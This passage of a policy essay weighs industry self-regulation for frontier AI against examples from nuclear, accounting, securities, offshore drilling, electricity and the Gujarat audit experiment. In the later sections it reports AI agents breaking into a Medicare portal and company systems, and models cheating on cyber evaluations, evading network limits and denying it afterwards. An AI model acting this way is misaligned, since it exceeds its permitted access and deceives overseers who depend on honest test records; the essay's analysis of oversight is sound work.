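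Under such an agreement, developers could promise one another to complete a test before release. But it couldn't force a developer to join, make the body's rules binding or let CAISI inspect anyone. Thomas would add pressure by having CAISI approve the body's standards and making compliance a condition of federal contracts. That might matter a great deal to companies with large government sales but very little to others.

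### Who sees the reports

A regulator also has to know whether it can keep an industry body's reports secret, and whether it should. The leading case, *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), began when a public interest group asked the NRC for INPO's reports on safety incidents at nuclear plants. INPO had given the reports to the NRC voluntarily, on condition that the agency would not release them without INPO's consent.

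The Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential commercial information. The D.C. Circuit held, by seven votes to four, that information a company provides voluntarily is confidential if the company would not normally release it to the public. The group pointed out that the NRC could have demanded the reports, and warned that agencies and industry might use voluntary submission to keep information from the public. The majority replied that the law does not require an agency to use its powers to maximize disclosure. For information that an agency compels, the court kept an older, stricter test, under which information is confidential if its release would harm the company's competitive position or the agency's future access to information.

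In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court made it easier to keep company information secret by dropping the requirement to show substantial competitive harm. Information is now confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. An AI agency that promised confidentiality could therefore probably withhold many safety reports, including some that it had required companies to submit.

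As with INPO's plant reports, secrecy encourages candour but makes it hard for outsiders to judge the reviewers. It can also hide whether the regulator ignored their warnings. Another reason for some secrecy in AI is that a detailed account of how to defeat a model's safeguards could help an attacker.

A reasonable compromise would give the regulator the full report and the public a summary. The summary could identify the model version, the tests, the result and any serious deficiency. To protect users, the company could delay publishing a deficiency until it had fixed the problem or a set deadline had passed, whichever came first. The consortium could withhold the names of employees its reviewers interviewed, as long as the regulator received the test results and the evidence behind them.

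Congress would need to make publication a legal duty. Federal officials can commit a crime by disclosing trade secrets without legal authority, so a cautious agency would otherwise tend to withhold too much. The companies could also agree to publish summaries without waiting for a statute.

### The European code of practice

The European Union set legal duties first, then offered developers a code of practice as one way to meet them. Its AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate those models, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Independent experts wrote the code after consulting industry and others, and it was published in July 2025. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, organised the work.

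A company that follows the code can rely on it to show compliance until formal European standards are ready. A company that declines must show in some other adequate way that it meets the same duties. Meta refused to sign and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but the Act still applies to both. SAFA has no comparable power over developers that stay outside it. Industry will have a larger role in the formal standards, because private bodies write them and, as Thomas notes, most of their participants come from industry.

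The Commission keeps its powers over companies that sign. Under the Act's timetable, it could enforce these duties from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself or through independent experts, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. The code also adopts a version of the compromise on secrecy. Signatories send the AI Office full reports on their models' risks. They also publish summaries, without the sensitive details, where the public needs the information to assess or reduce those risks.

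On the scale of reliance, the code is at the same level as INPO accreditation: it is one way to meet a rule. But INPO sends evaluators to each plant, while a developer that signs the code still does much of the assessment itself, sometimes with outside evaluators. The AI Office has a standard to check against and the power to investigate, but no industry body carries out inspections that would reduce the office's work.

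## Controlling conflicts of interest

The law may let a regulator accept a private reviewer's findings, but the reviewer may still have reasons to go easy on the firm. A regulator can look for them by asking six questions:

- Who pays the reviewer? An auditor may soften a report to keep a client.
- Who picks the reviewer? Firms tend to prefer lenient auditors, so an auditor who wants work has reason to become known as one.
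- Who sits on the board? Directors from member firms may vote against a penalty that could later fall on their own companies.
- Who writes the standard? Its authors can make it easy for their own firms to meet and hard for newcomers.
- Where do the staff work next? An inspector who hopes to join a company has reason not to offend it.
- What else does the body do? If it sells advice, it may end up judging its own work, and if it lobbies, it may want to keep bad news quiet.

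### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on the first two questions comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 its more polluting plants have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported the readings to the state regulator. As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could disqualify any that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three consecutive years. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that typically cost around 40,000 to do properly, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements.

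Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their sample was all 473 plants that had to submit these audits in two regions, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose about half the plants at random and left the other half under the old system. For the chosen plants, they made four changes over 2009 and 2010:

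1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. They paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

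Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported only 7 per cent of these plants as over the limit for particles in the air, but the colleges found 59 per cent over the limit. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limits.

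The new arrangement cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. By a rough estimate from the published averages, auditors hired by the plants passed about 65 per cent of the readings that broke a limit, compared with about 14 per cent under the new arrangement. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants that had not chosen or paid them, so incentives explain the difference better than the auditors' honesty or skill.

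About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new arrangement than at the others. The fall was mainly in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group inflate this estimate, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

Nearly all of the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The regulator's penalties probably explain this, because accurate reports changed what plants did where the plants expected the regulator to act on them. When a plant was slightly over a limit, the regulator rarely threatened to close it or cut off its power, but took one of these steps more than 70 per cent of the time when pollution exceeded ten times the limit.

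Every plant in the reformed group got all four changes, so the experiment shows their combined effect but not how much each contributed. There is weaker evidence on two of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, though something else could have changed at the same time. At plants under the old system, auditors also reported more accurately after one of their clients in that group received a surprise repeat visit. The experiment never tested random assignment and pooled fees on their own, so a regulator that adopted only those two could not count on the same result. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on one another. Without repeat visits, for example, an auditor could keep the higher fee or share it with the plant.

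They put the cost at around $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but call both figures tentative. They warn that the effect could fade after two years if the people making the repeat visits began to collude with the auditors.

### When accounting firms reviewed one another

Peer review among competing firms can also fail, as it did in US accounting. From 1977, the large firms that audited public companies reviewed one another every three years under a programme run by their professional body, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Public Oversight Board monitored the reviews, but the profession funded it. In 2000, when the board planned to investigate whether audit firms were breaking rules on their independence from clients, the profession refused to fund the work.

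None of the largest firms failed a review in the programme's first 25 years. By the end of that period there were only five, and each could expect a competitor to review its work soon. A harsh review of one firm could also make clients and politicians doubt the others.

One of the five, Arthur Andersen, audited the energy company Enron. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services, so Andersen risked losing the other work as well as the audit if it upset Enron. Enron went bankrupt in December 2001 after admitting that it had overstated its profits for years. A month later, Andersen announced that it had passed its latest peer review, by Deloitte & Touche. Reviewers look at a sample of audits and can easily miss a bad one, so one mistaken pass proves little, but sampling is a weaker explanation for a quarter of a century without a failed review.

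In July 2002 Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). It is a private non-profit corporation, but the SEC appoints its five members, and no more than two may be accountants. It sets auditing standards, inspects audit firms and can punish them. Public companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory fee, so the audit firms can't cut off its funding, as they did to the old board.

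The Act also stopped auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to someone else after five years, and members of the audit team must wait a year before taking a top financial job with the client. Duflo and colleagues note that three former SEC chairmen had testified in favour of making companies change audit firms, but Congress did not require it. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, but Congress moved the choice from managers to a committee of independent directors and relied on government-supervised inspections to catch problems this did not prevent.

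The new board, the PCAOB, also had conflicts of interest. KPMG, one of the largest audit firms, hired people from the PCAOB and through them obtained secret lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. Some of the information came from an employee who was still at the PCAOB and wanted a job at KPMG. KPMG staff improved the files before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 the firm paid a $50 million penalty for this and for cheating on training examinations.

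The PCAOB is still operating, but it is loosening some of its rules. In June 2026 it proposed dropping a requirement that the largest audit firms employ an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). In August it planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate within weeks (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). It has since revised its agenda after its first public comment period (Hagy 2026, *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period*), and it was still proposing rules in November. A body whose members the government appoints can become more lenient when the government does, even if the industry has no say in its budget, though these changes don't show that the PCAOB's inspections have weakened.

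### An offshore safety centre inside a lobby

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven workers and started a huge oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The presidential commission that investigated wanted the oil industry to set up a safety institute similar to INPO, but it did not want the American Petroleum Institute (API) to run it. API wrote many of the technical standards that the government had adopted for offshore drilling, but it was also the industry's main lobbyist. The commission thought that API's lobbying made it unreliable as a standard setter.

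Two months after the commission reported, API announced that it would host the new body, the Center for Offshore Safety. The Center develops guidance on managing safety and accredits the firms that audit offshore companies. It also gained a role in federal regulation, because a 2013 rule required offshore operators to use accredited auditors and the regulator approved the Center to accredit those auditors.

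There were practical reasons for the choice. API already had engineers, committees and procedures for writing standards, and a separate organisation would have taken longer to build. API also manages the Center apart from its lobbyists, but both work for API. If audits found the same dangerous weakness at many companies, the Center would have reason to publicise it, while lobbyists arguing against a new rule would have reason to keep it quiet. Outsiders would have trouble telling whether this had happened, because the Center publishes its members' safety data in combined form.

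Nuclear utilities instead have INPO evaluate plants and the Nuclear Energy Institute lobby. SAFA's founders could also separate these roles at little cost by giving SAFA its own board and budget and barring it from lobbying. Its staff could still answer legislators' technical questions in public.

### FINRA's board and budget

Brokers have gone further than oil companies in separating the reviewer from the firms, but only after a scandal. FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, owned the Nasdaq stock market and policed the dealers who traded on it. In 1996 the SEC found that the association had failed to stop dealers from keeping trading costs artificially high, partly because those dealers had too much influence over it. The association agreed to give people from outside the industry at least half the seats on its board and to separate policing dealers from running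 the market.

FINRA's board now has 12 public governors and 10 industry governors, according to Thomas. Public governors may not have a material business relationship with a member firm, while industry governors must have a current or recent connection with one. Brokers fund FINRA mainly through compulsory fees. Most brokers can't do business without belonging to FINRA, so they can't threaten to leave over a harsh examination.

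Thomas wants AI to copy this model because industry money could pay for engineers who earn about $1 million a year, a salary Congress would not let a government agency offer. He accepts that companies may capture the body, so that it serves them instead of the public, but thinks any regulator faces that danger. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI*, a summary of his earlier proposal, argues that technology companies already influence policy through opaque lobbying and that a self-regulatory organisation would replace this lobbying with a formal, public process. That seems too hopeful, since nothing would stop the companies from using the formal process and continuing to lobby privately.

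Thomas's design changes FINRA's in several ways. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. Developers would elect the industry governors together instead of each getting a seat, which would make it harder for one company to push rules that suit only itself. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. A new independent governor would need majority support from both the industry governors and the existing independents. Thomas wants this last rule to produce governors whom the industry respects, but it would also let developers block anyone they thought too strict.

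Thomas would fund the body through a levy on companies that supply computing power, with upper and lower limits on the rate set by law. He expects this to reduce any one developer's financial influence. Some influence would remain, because Google and Microsoft both sell computing power and develop AI models. The legal limits on the rate would probably give more protection, since suppliers could not respond to a bad report by refusing to pay.

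*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) argues against relying on such a body. Steele, a former Treasury official writing for the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, would give self-regulatory organisations a narrow role but not let them replace public oversight. He worries that policymakers will lock in a system that benefits a few established companies and their investors and harms the public. *Fear Itself*, by his colleague Wilkins (2026), adds that companies can use safety as a "moat" against competitors. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) proposes that Congress create a new expert agency to enforce rules on safety testing.

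Critics on the right have a different complaint. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) supports a FINRA for AI but cites an earlier Examiner article that called such organisations opaque and unaccountable. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, recounts how gaps in self-regulation led Congress to give the SEC more power over these organisations in 1975. It also warns that closer supervision slows them down, and speed is one of the main reasons for wanting one in AI.

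An independent majority only partly answers Steele. It can stop Google from using the body against a competitor, but it does less about interests all the established developers share, such as a threshold that burdens newcomers. Thomas recognises this problem and would have the supervising agency, not the industry body, set the threshold. His plan therefore depends on a capable public agency, as Steele's does. They disagree mainly over how much of the work that agency should do itself.

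FINRA's recent record gives Steele some support. FINRA is moving certain firms from an examination every four years to one every six, according to FinTech Global's *FINRA loosens grip as deregulation push accelerates*, and brought in two people with industry ties to review its enforcement. Its chief executive, Robert Cook, has called for a regulatory structure with "more industry voice", as quoted in InvestmentNews' *SEC, FINRA partnership necessary to 'keep a pulse on the market'*. Fewer examinations may be sensible for low-risk firms, but FINRA is making this change even though public governors hold a majority on its board.

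### When AI developers hire their own auditors

Under the Accord, each company hires its own auditor, as the Gujarat plants did. The Accord doesn't define independence or explain how to handle conflicts, as Desai points out in *Schellman CEO* (2026). Desai is the chief executive of Schellman, which sells AI audits, so she could gain from rules that favour established, accredited auditors, but her description of the gap is correct.

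Desai gives the example of an evaluator who helped to design the controls it is now testing. Another might agree to leave the biggest risks out of its evaluation, and customers could then mistake its favourable report for approval of the whole system. She wants auditors to disclose their business ties before they start, explain their methods and accept independent review of their work. These steps would help readers to judge a report, but disclosure alone won't remove the pressure on an auditor. That pressure existed in Gujarat even though everyone knew that the plants were paying the auditors.

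The effect found in Gujarat may be larger or smaller for AI. A second inspector can measure a chimney's emissions again, but whether a developer's monitoring works "as intended" is partly a matter of judgement, so a biased answer is harder to expose. On the other hand, AI auditors are few and well known, and one that approved a dangerous model could lose its reputation. Duflo and colleagues agree that auditors in concentrated markets have better incentives, but add that recent American history shows this is not enough without oversight. The risk to its reputation did not prevent Arthur Andersen's audit failures, for example.

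The signatories could reduce the conflict without waiting for Congress. Each could let its independent board committee choose the auditor, as the law requires of US public companies. But the committee may not meet until late January, a month after the deadline for hiring an auditor. A company that has already signed a contract could still let the committee control the auditor's fee, scope of work and dismissal. It could also promise to keep the auditor for several years, buy no consulting from it and publish the scope of the audit.

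SAFA's plan to certify auditors creates another conflict, because its founders would also be the auditors' clients. If an auditor severely criticised one founder, SAFA could withdraw the certificate that the auditor needed to work for any of them. People whom the developers do not employ or pay should therefore make decisions on certificates, and an auditor that loses its certificate should be able to appeal outside SAFA.

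### What the remedies cost when auditors are scarce

In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year, and more wanted the work than the researchers could use. Frontier AI has far fewer potential evaluators. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that most researchers who could evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them, and that nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Outside evaluators also depend on the companies. For example, METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, receives computing credits from AI developers it works with. A rule against every financial tie could therefore exclude some of the best-qualified people.

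| Remedy | What it is meant to prevent | Cost when few auditors qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | Firms choosing a lenient auditor | The draw may produce someone without the right skills, and a firm can guess who is coming |
| Pooled fees | Auditors losing income because of a bad report | Fees must be high enough to compete with developers' salaries |
| Rotation | Auditors growing too close to a firm | Each new auditor has to learn the firm's systems, and soon everyone has worked for everyone |
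| Cooling-off periods | Auditors pleasing a future employer | Experts may refuse audit work that closes off better-paid jobs |
| A majority of independent directors | Member firms blocking strict rules or penalties | Directors who know less than the developers may defer to them |

These drawbacks add up when a regulator combines the remedies. Suppose five organisations can audit a frontier developer, but two have advised it recently and a third has just finished its permitted term. A random draw can then choose only between the remaining two, and rotation would alternate between them. If one of the two lacks experience with biological risks, the developer may know in advance who will audit it.

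The shortage affects pooled fees least, because the same auditors can still do the work. Pooling also stops a client from punishing auditors by withholding payment. The government should set or approve the rate, though, because competing developers might break antitrust law if they agreed on what to pay auditors. An independent majority on the board is also practical. A board needs perhaps a dozen people who can weigh evidence and resist pressure, and Thomas argues that they need not be eminent AI scientists. The board should have some technical staff of its own, or it will depend on the developers' account of what is feasible.

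Random assignment would work better if auditors were drawn from a list of those qualified for a particular task, such as testing cyber capabilities. A developer could object to an auditor for a stated reason, such as the auditor's work for a competitor, but an outsider would decide whether the objection was fair. Assignments should probably last several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer terms where an auditor needs a lot of time to learn a client's affairs, and AI developers' training and monitoring systems are at least as complicated as many companies' accounts.

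Rotation looks like the weakest of the five. Gujarat limited how long a firm could audit the same plant, but the reports were still unreliable because each new auditor still depended on the plant for approval and payment. Replacing the people who lead the audit, rather than the whole firm, every few years, as US accounting does, brings in a fresh view without losing everything the firm has learned.

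Cooling-off periods can be narrow. Banning auditors for a year from joining a developer they have just audited would deal with the most direct conflict and leave them free to work elsewhere in the industry. Paying them during that year would make the ban easier to accept. Movement in the other direction also needs a rule. Thomas would let developers lend staff to the committees that draft technical rules, which is a sensible way to share scarce expertise, but those employees should not help judge their own company's models.

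None of the five remedies replaces the repeat readings that the engineering colleges took in Gujarat. The colleges were qualified to audit only a different class of plant, so they could not lose the plants they rechecked as clients. In the United States, CAISI could do similar checks, since it doesn't sell audits to developers, but it would need enough staff and a right to see the models.

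## Writing standards that can be checked

The colleges that rechecked Gujarat's auditors could compare each reading with a numerical limit. Someone rechecking an AI developer's auditor has no comparable standard in the Accord. Until SAFA or someone else specifies what the developers' promises mean, a regulator will struggle to show that an auditor reached the wrong answer.

### Process, performance and outcome

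A safety standard can require a firm to have a process, to keep a control working at a stated level, or to achieve an outcome. For example, overgrown trees touching power lines in Ohio helped start the blackout of August 2003, and a regulator could try to prevent a repeat by applying any of these three kinds of standard to tree trimming.

A process standard would require each utility to have a trimming plan. An inspector can read the plan, interview the manager responsible and check the crews' work records. Such standards suit work where the best method varies between firms, as with the systems approach to training at nuclear plants. But a utility can write an excellent plan and still trim too little, and an AI developer could set up an incident team that meets every week without stopping any incidents.

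A performance standard would set a minimum distance between branches and lines, which an inspector can measure. The utility could still trim only where it expects the inspector to look, or meet a target that misses the real danger. One grid standard, for example, requires operators to keep their average imbalance between supply and demand within set limits for 90 per cent of ten-minute periods. An operator can exceed the limits in about 14 periods a day, and a large excess counts the same as a small one. A Texas study found that ten control areas each met this standard, but their combined performance did not. AI developers could have the same problem if each one's monitoring met its target but a criminal split an attack among several developers' models.

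An outcome standard would forbid power cuts caused by trees. This is closest to what the public wants, and an inspector can count the power cuts. But a utility with overgrown lines may pass for years through luck, or blame a fault on the weather, so outcome standards work best for frequent, visible failures. For rare disasters, a regulator needs performance standards, plus process standards for whatever nobody can yet measure.

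### How electricity standards became enforceable

Before 2005, American utilities followed voluntary reliability standards written by their own industry body, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC, not the nuclear regulator, the NRC). The 2003 blackout affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. A joint task force found that several organisations had violated NERC's standards and that these violations had contributed directly to the blackout. It recommended making the standards mandatory, with penalties for violations, and correcting some of them.

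Congress made the standards mandatory in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. A single certified industry body writes them, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) decides whether to approve them. Either body can enforce an approved standard, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. FERC certified NERC in 2006, which made it a self-regulatory organisation under federal supervision.

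NERC submitted 107 standards, nearly all of them inherited from the voluntary system. FERC's *Mandatory Reliability Standards for the Bulk-Power System* (2007) approved 83 and left the other 24 pending, so compliance with those 24 stayed voluntary. Most of the 24 were "fill-in-the-blank" standards, which told regional organisations to supply missing criteria or procedures. FERC could not judge these standards without seeing what the regions would write. One of them left the regions to decide what data utilities must supply for computer models of the grid. FERC also doubted that NERC could enforce this standard, because it placed the duty on the regional organisations.

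FERC also ordered significant improvements to 56 of the approved standards. Companies objected to phrases such as "as soon as possible", "sufficient" and "where practical". MISO, which runs the grid across much of the Midwest, complained that explanatory notes now looked like binding requirements. Another Midwestern group traced some requirements to an old operating manual whose writers had never meant them as rules. People write advice for readers who want to follow it, so an AI regulator could make the same mistake by turning SAFA's guidance into law word for word.

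FERC approved the flawed standards because utilities were already following most of them, and sending them back would have left nothing to enforce. It held that a requirement must state what a firm has to do but need not describe every violation, since too much detail could allow unforeseen dangerous conduct. Penalties would apply only where a firm knew, or should have known, that it was breaking a standard. NERC wanted to calculate most penalties but not collect them until the end of 2007. FERC refused a formal trial period but told NERC to concentrate on the most serious violations until then.

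The parties also argued about evidence. NERC had identified 21 standards that lacked either "measures", meaning the evidence a firm must show to prove compliance, or levels for grading the severity of a violation. FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility whose lines had touched the trees in 2003, argued that such standards gave no clear test of compliance. FERC replied that it could enforce a clear requirement without either, and it reaffirmed its decision that July. That is reasonable for an agency judging a case itself, but a regulator that relies on someone else's reviews needs standards that specify the evidence. If the industry's reviewer accepts a written policy as proof and the regulator's inspector wants test results, they may reach different verdicts even if both are careful.

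### Ordering a better standard

FERC can approve a reliability standard that NERC proposes, send back all or part of it, or order NERC to draft one on a specific problem by a deadline, but it cannot write a standard itself. It must give due weight to NERC's technical expertise and must not defer to NERC on how a standard would affect competition. An AI law should copy the rule on competition, because SAFA's threshold may keep out competitors.

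In 2007 FERC often approved a standard while ordering NERC to improve it, so the old version remained enforceable in the meantime. Many utilities complained that FERC's instructions were too detailed and would bypass the industry's own drafting process. FERC agreed to accept an alternative if NERC could show that it would deal with the problem equally well, so the industry's engineers had to address the problem but could choose how.

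The drawback was delay. In November 2013, more than six years later, NERC still had over 150 FERC instructions to deal with, and FERC withdrew 41 of them. In the same decision, *Retirement of Requirements in Reliability Standards* (2013), FERC let NERC drop 34 requirements that gave little protection or duplicated others. It approved the removal of another 18 in *Electric Reliability Organization Proposal to Retire Requirements in Reliability Standards* (2020).

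FERC also worried that NERC's members would agree only on weak standards, so it had NERC report quarterly for three years on how members voted, including any case where they rejected a standard and then passed a weaker one. An AI regulator could ask SAFA for the same information. Comparing a rejected draft with the final version would take little effort and would show what the developers were unwilling to accept.

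### Six parts of a checkable requirement

A requirement that two inspectors can check in the same way specifies who must do what, by when and to what level, which record will prove it, and what exceptions apply. Drafters tend to neglect the record. Some of NERC's standards set no period for keeping data, and companies proposed periods of three or five years. Others warned that detailed operating data could be too bulky to keep for that long. FERC declined to set one period for every standard. One transmission company suggested keeping records for at least as long as the interval between audits, which is a sensible minimum because the records must still exist when auditors come to check them.

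### The Australian portal incident

An incident in Australia shows what happens without such a requirement. Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending for the company's own staff. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files. Documents released to parliament, and summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), show how slowly the news travelled:

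- By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident during a review of billions of past agent runs.
- On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. It used an inbox meant for security tips from the public.
- On 11 September, almost 36 hours after the email arrived, the agency's staff found it in a daily check.
- On 15 September they confirmed the weakness in the portal, and the government's cyber security centre received a report the same day, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026).
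- The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI's email.

The first notice therefore came 83 days after the break-in and about four weeks after OpenAI had recorded it. A rule to "report serious incidents promptly" might not have led to an earlier notice. OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent reached personal information, so it could have argued that the incident was not serious. It could also have called four weeks prompt, given the size of its review. Prime Minister Albanese accepted that the direct effects were minor but called the incident completely unacceptable, according to Information Age. After a separate incident, OpenAI said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misbehaviour in training, testing and use, as quoted in Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

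The table turns the vague rule into a checkable one. The numbers are illustrative.

| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Who | The developer of the AI agent, even if a contractor runs the test |
| What | Report any case in which an agent enters a computer system or opens non-public files without the owner's permission, whether or not it does damage. This covers training, testing, internal use and public use |
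| By when | Screen every run with internet access within seven days. Send a first notice within 72 hours of the first alert from a person or a monitor, and a full report within 14 days |
| To whom | The regulator's incident desk, which has staff on duty day and night, and the owner of the system. The developer must keep trying until the desk confirms receipt |
| To what level | Report every qualifying case. Screening must also catch at least 95 per cent of the simulated break-ins that the regulator adds to a copy of the logs |
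| Which record | Time-stamped logs of each agent's actions, each alert and each person who opened it. The developer keeps these for two years or until the next inspection ends, whichever is later |
| Exceptions | Systems whose owner agreed to the test in writing beforehand |

The trigger is unauthorised access because an inspector can usually establish that from logs, whereas people can argue for weeks about whether an incident was serious. The trigger also doesn't depend on what the developer believed at the time. In another set of incidents, Anthropic had told its model Claude that a hacking exercise was a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner, Claude could reach the internet, and it broke into three companies' systems, according to The Nightly's *Anthropic’s Claude AI model hacked three companies during safety testing*. Under the rule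 in the table, Anthropic would have had to report these cases even if the mistake was innocent.

The rule sets a deadline for screening as well as for reporting, because a company would benefit from not looking if the reporting deadline ran only from discovery. In the Australian case, the 72-hour limit alone would have required a notice by 15 August, 26 days before OpenAI sent one. If screening had also caught the break-in within seven days, the notice would have been due by 29 June, 73 days before OpenAI sent it. Employees could not read billions of runs, so the screening would have to be largely automatic, and a regulator would need to check that it worked.

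Outsiders can also raise the first alert. On 3 August the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another company had exceeded the limits of a cyber test. OpenAI then promised "clearer incident-notification and escalation processes". An inspector could not check that promise, because it includes no standard for clarity and no start date.

To check compliance with the rule in the table, an inspector would pick a period and obtain a list of all agent runs with internet access. The list should come from computing or network records that the incident team doesn't control. The inspector would then:

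1. confirm that there is a log for every run on the list;
2. search the logs for unauthorised access, including in runs that the company's monitor did not flag;
3. match each case to a report that the regulator received;
4. compare the time of the first alert with the time of the report.

A company would violate the standard if it failed to report an incident or to log a run. If missing logs were not a violation, a company could avoid a reporting penalty by deleting the evidence. Searching logs for incidents is feasible, since Anthropic found its own by reviewing the logs of more than 141,000 test runs.

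However, a strict rule may discourage candour. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that the Australian parliament's AI committee recommended barring regulators from using mandatory reports of possible unauthorised activity to penalise the companies that file them, while still allowing independent investigations. This protection would encourage early reports, but it should not excuse late or missing ones. It would also make the logs more important, because the regulator could use them to establish the facts without relying on the company's report.

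Australia plans to put its reporting duty before parliament in 2027. The government has accepted a recommendation to consider deadlines for reporting both misbehaviour by AI systems and cyber incidents involving agents. But as Piper Alderman notes, it has not yet defined "incident" or "rapidly". It will also have to organise how it handles the reports it receives, since nine days passed between OpenAI's email and a warning to the prime minister's office.

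### Why tests of AI models are harder to standardise

An incident rule can stay useful for years, because unauthorised access will mean much the same thing for the next model. Tests of what a model can do, or how it behaves, become outdated much faster. Once every new model answers nearly all the questions correctly, the test can't distinguish a model just past a danger threshold from one far beyond it. A result may also stop applying even if the model doesn't change. An expert quoted in Scimex's *Expert Reaction* warned after another agent's break-in that the system might behave very differently with other tools, access, time or safeguards. A standard should therefore specify these conditions and the model version, and require a new test when any of them changes substantially.

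Developers can also deliberately train a model to pass a test they know, or the test questions might enter the training data from the internet. The model could then refuse the exact weapons questions in the test but answer them when they are reworded, so its score would improve without making the public safer.

Models sometimes cheat on tests without help from their developers. AISI put five leading models through 475 cyber test runs each, and all five tried to cheat, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). They looked up answers online, got around network restrictions or probed the testing software. When asked afterwards, they admitted wrongdoing less than half the time. More capable models did not cheat more often, and AISI thinks the behaviour depends mainly on how developers train them.

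Cheating of this kind usually makes a model look more capable than it is. In a test for a dangerous skill, this may cause a false alarm, which is tolerable. The mistake is more serious when a high score counts as proof that a model can do safety work, such as spotting attacks, because a model that does this work badly could then be relied on to do it. In either case, the standard should require the full record of what the model did, because neither a score nor the model's own account is reliable evidence.

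Models may also recognise that they are being tested. A model that suspects a test won't necessarily behave differently, but its good behaviour is then weaker evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use. Testers should therefore report how often a model said it suspected a test, and compare its conduct in tests with logs of real work, where it has less reason to think it is being assessed. Those logs may not reveal everything, though. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports, based on the institute's pre-release tests, that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving AI system are weakening.

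### Secret tests, frequent revision and expiry dates

An AI regulator could keep its test questions secret to stop developers from training models towards the test. But a firm can't fairly be punished for failing a standard it wasn't allowed to read, so the regulator could withhold only the questions and publish which dangerous capability is being tested, the kind of task, the scoring method and the pass mark. Driving test authorities similarly publish the skills they assess but not the route. Developers should be able to challenge a faulty question before an independent expert.

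Test questions don't stay secret forever, though. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer may be able to read the questions in its own logs. People also leak confidential information, as they did when KPMG obtained a stolen list of inspections. Testers therefore need a large stock of questions and should retire those they have used. Secrecy also doesn't stop a model from recognizing a test, since it can identify an artificial situation without having seen the question before.

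Frequent revision keeps a test relevant but makes results harder to compare. If a new model scores worse than the last one, the model may be worse or the test may be harder. Running the old and new tests once on the same model would show how their scores relate. A regulator also can't put every new question through a process as slow as NERC's, where FERC took nearly a year to rule on the first 107 standards. It could instead formally approve the duty and the scoring method and leave the questions to the testers.

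Expiry dates would make the industry keep its tests current, but members who disliked a standard could let it lapse by not agreeing on a replacement. FERC avoids this by keeping each standard in force until it approves a new one, though this leaves some useless requirements in place for years.

For AI, it is better to let test results expire but keep the duty in force. A developer would always have to show that its model stayed below a danger threshold, but a pass might count as proof for only six months, or until the model or its safeguards changed substantially. If the industry had no current test ready when a pass expired, the regulator could briefly extend the old test, with published reasons, or run its own test. Consortium members would then have a reason to finish the new test on time, because they would lose an easy way to prove compliance if it were late.

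## Planning the regulator's own inspections

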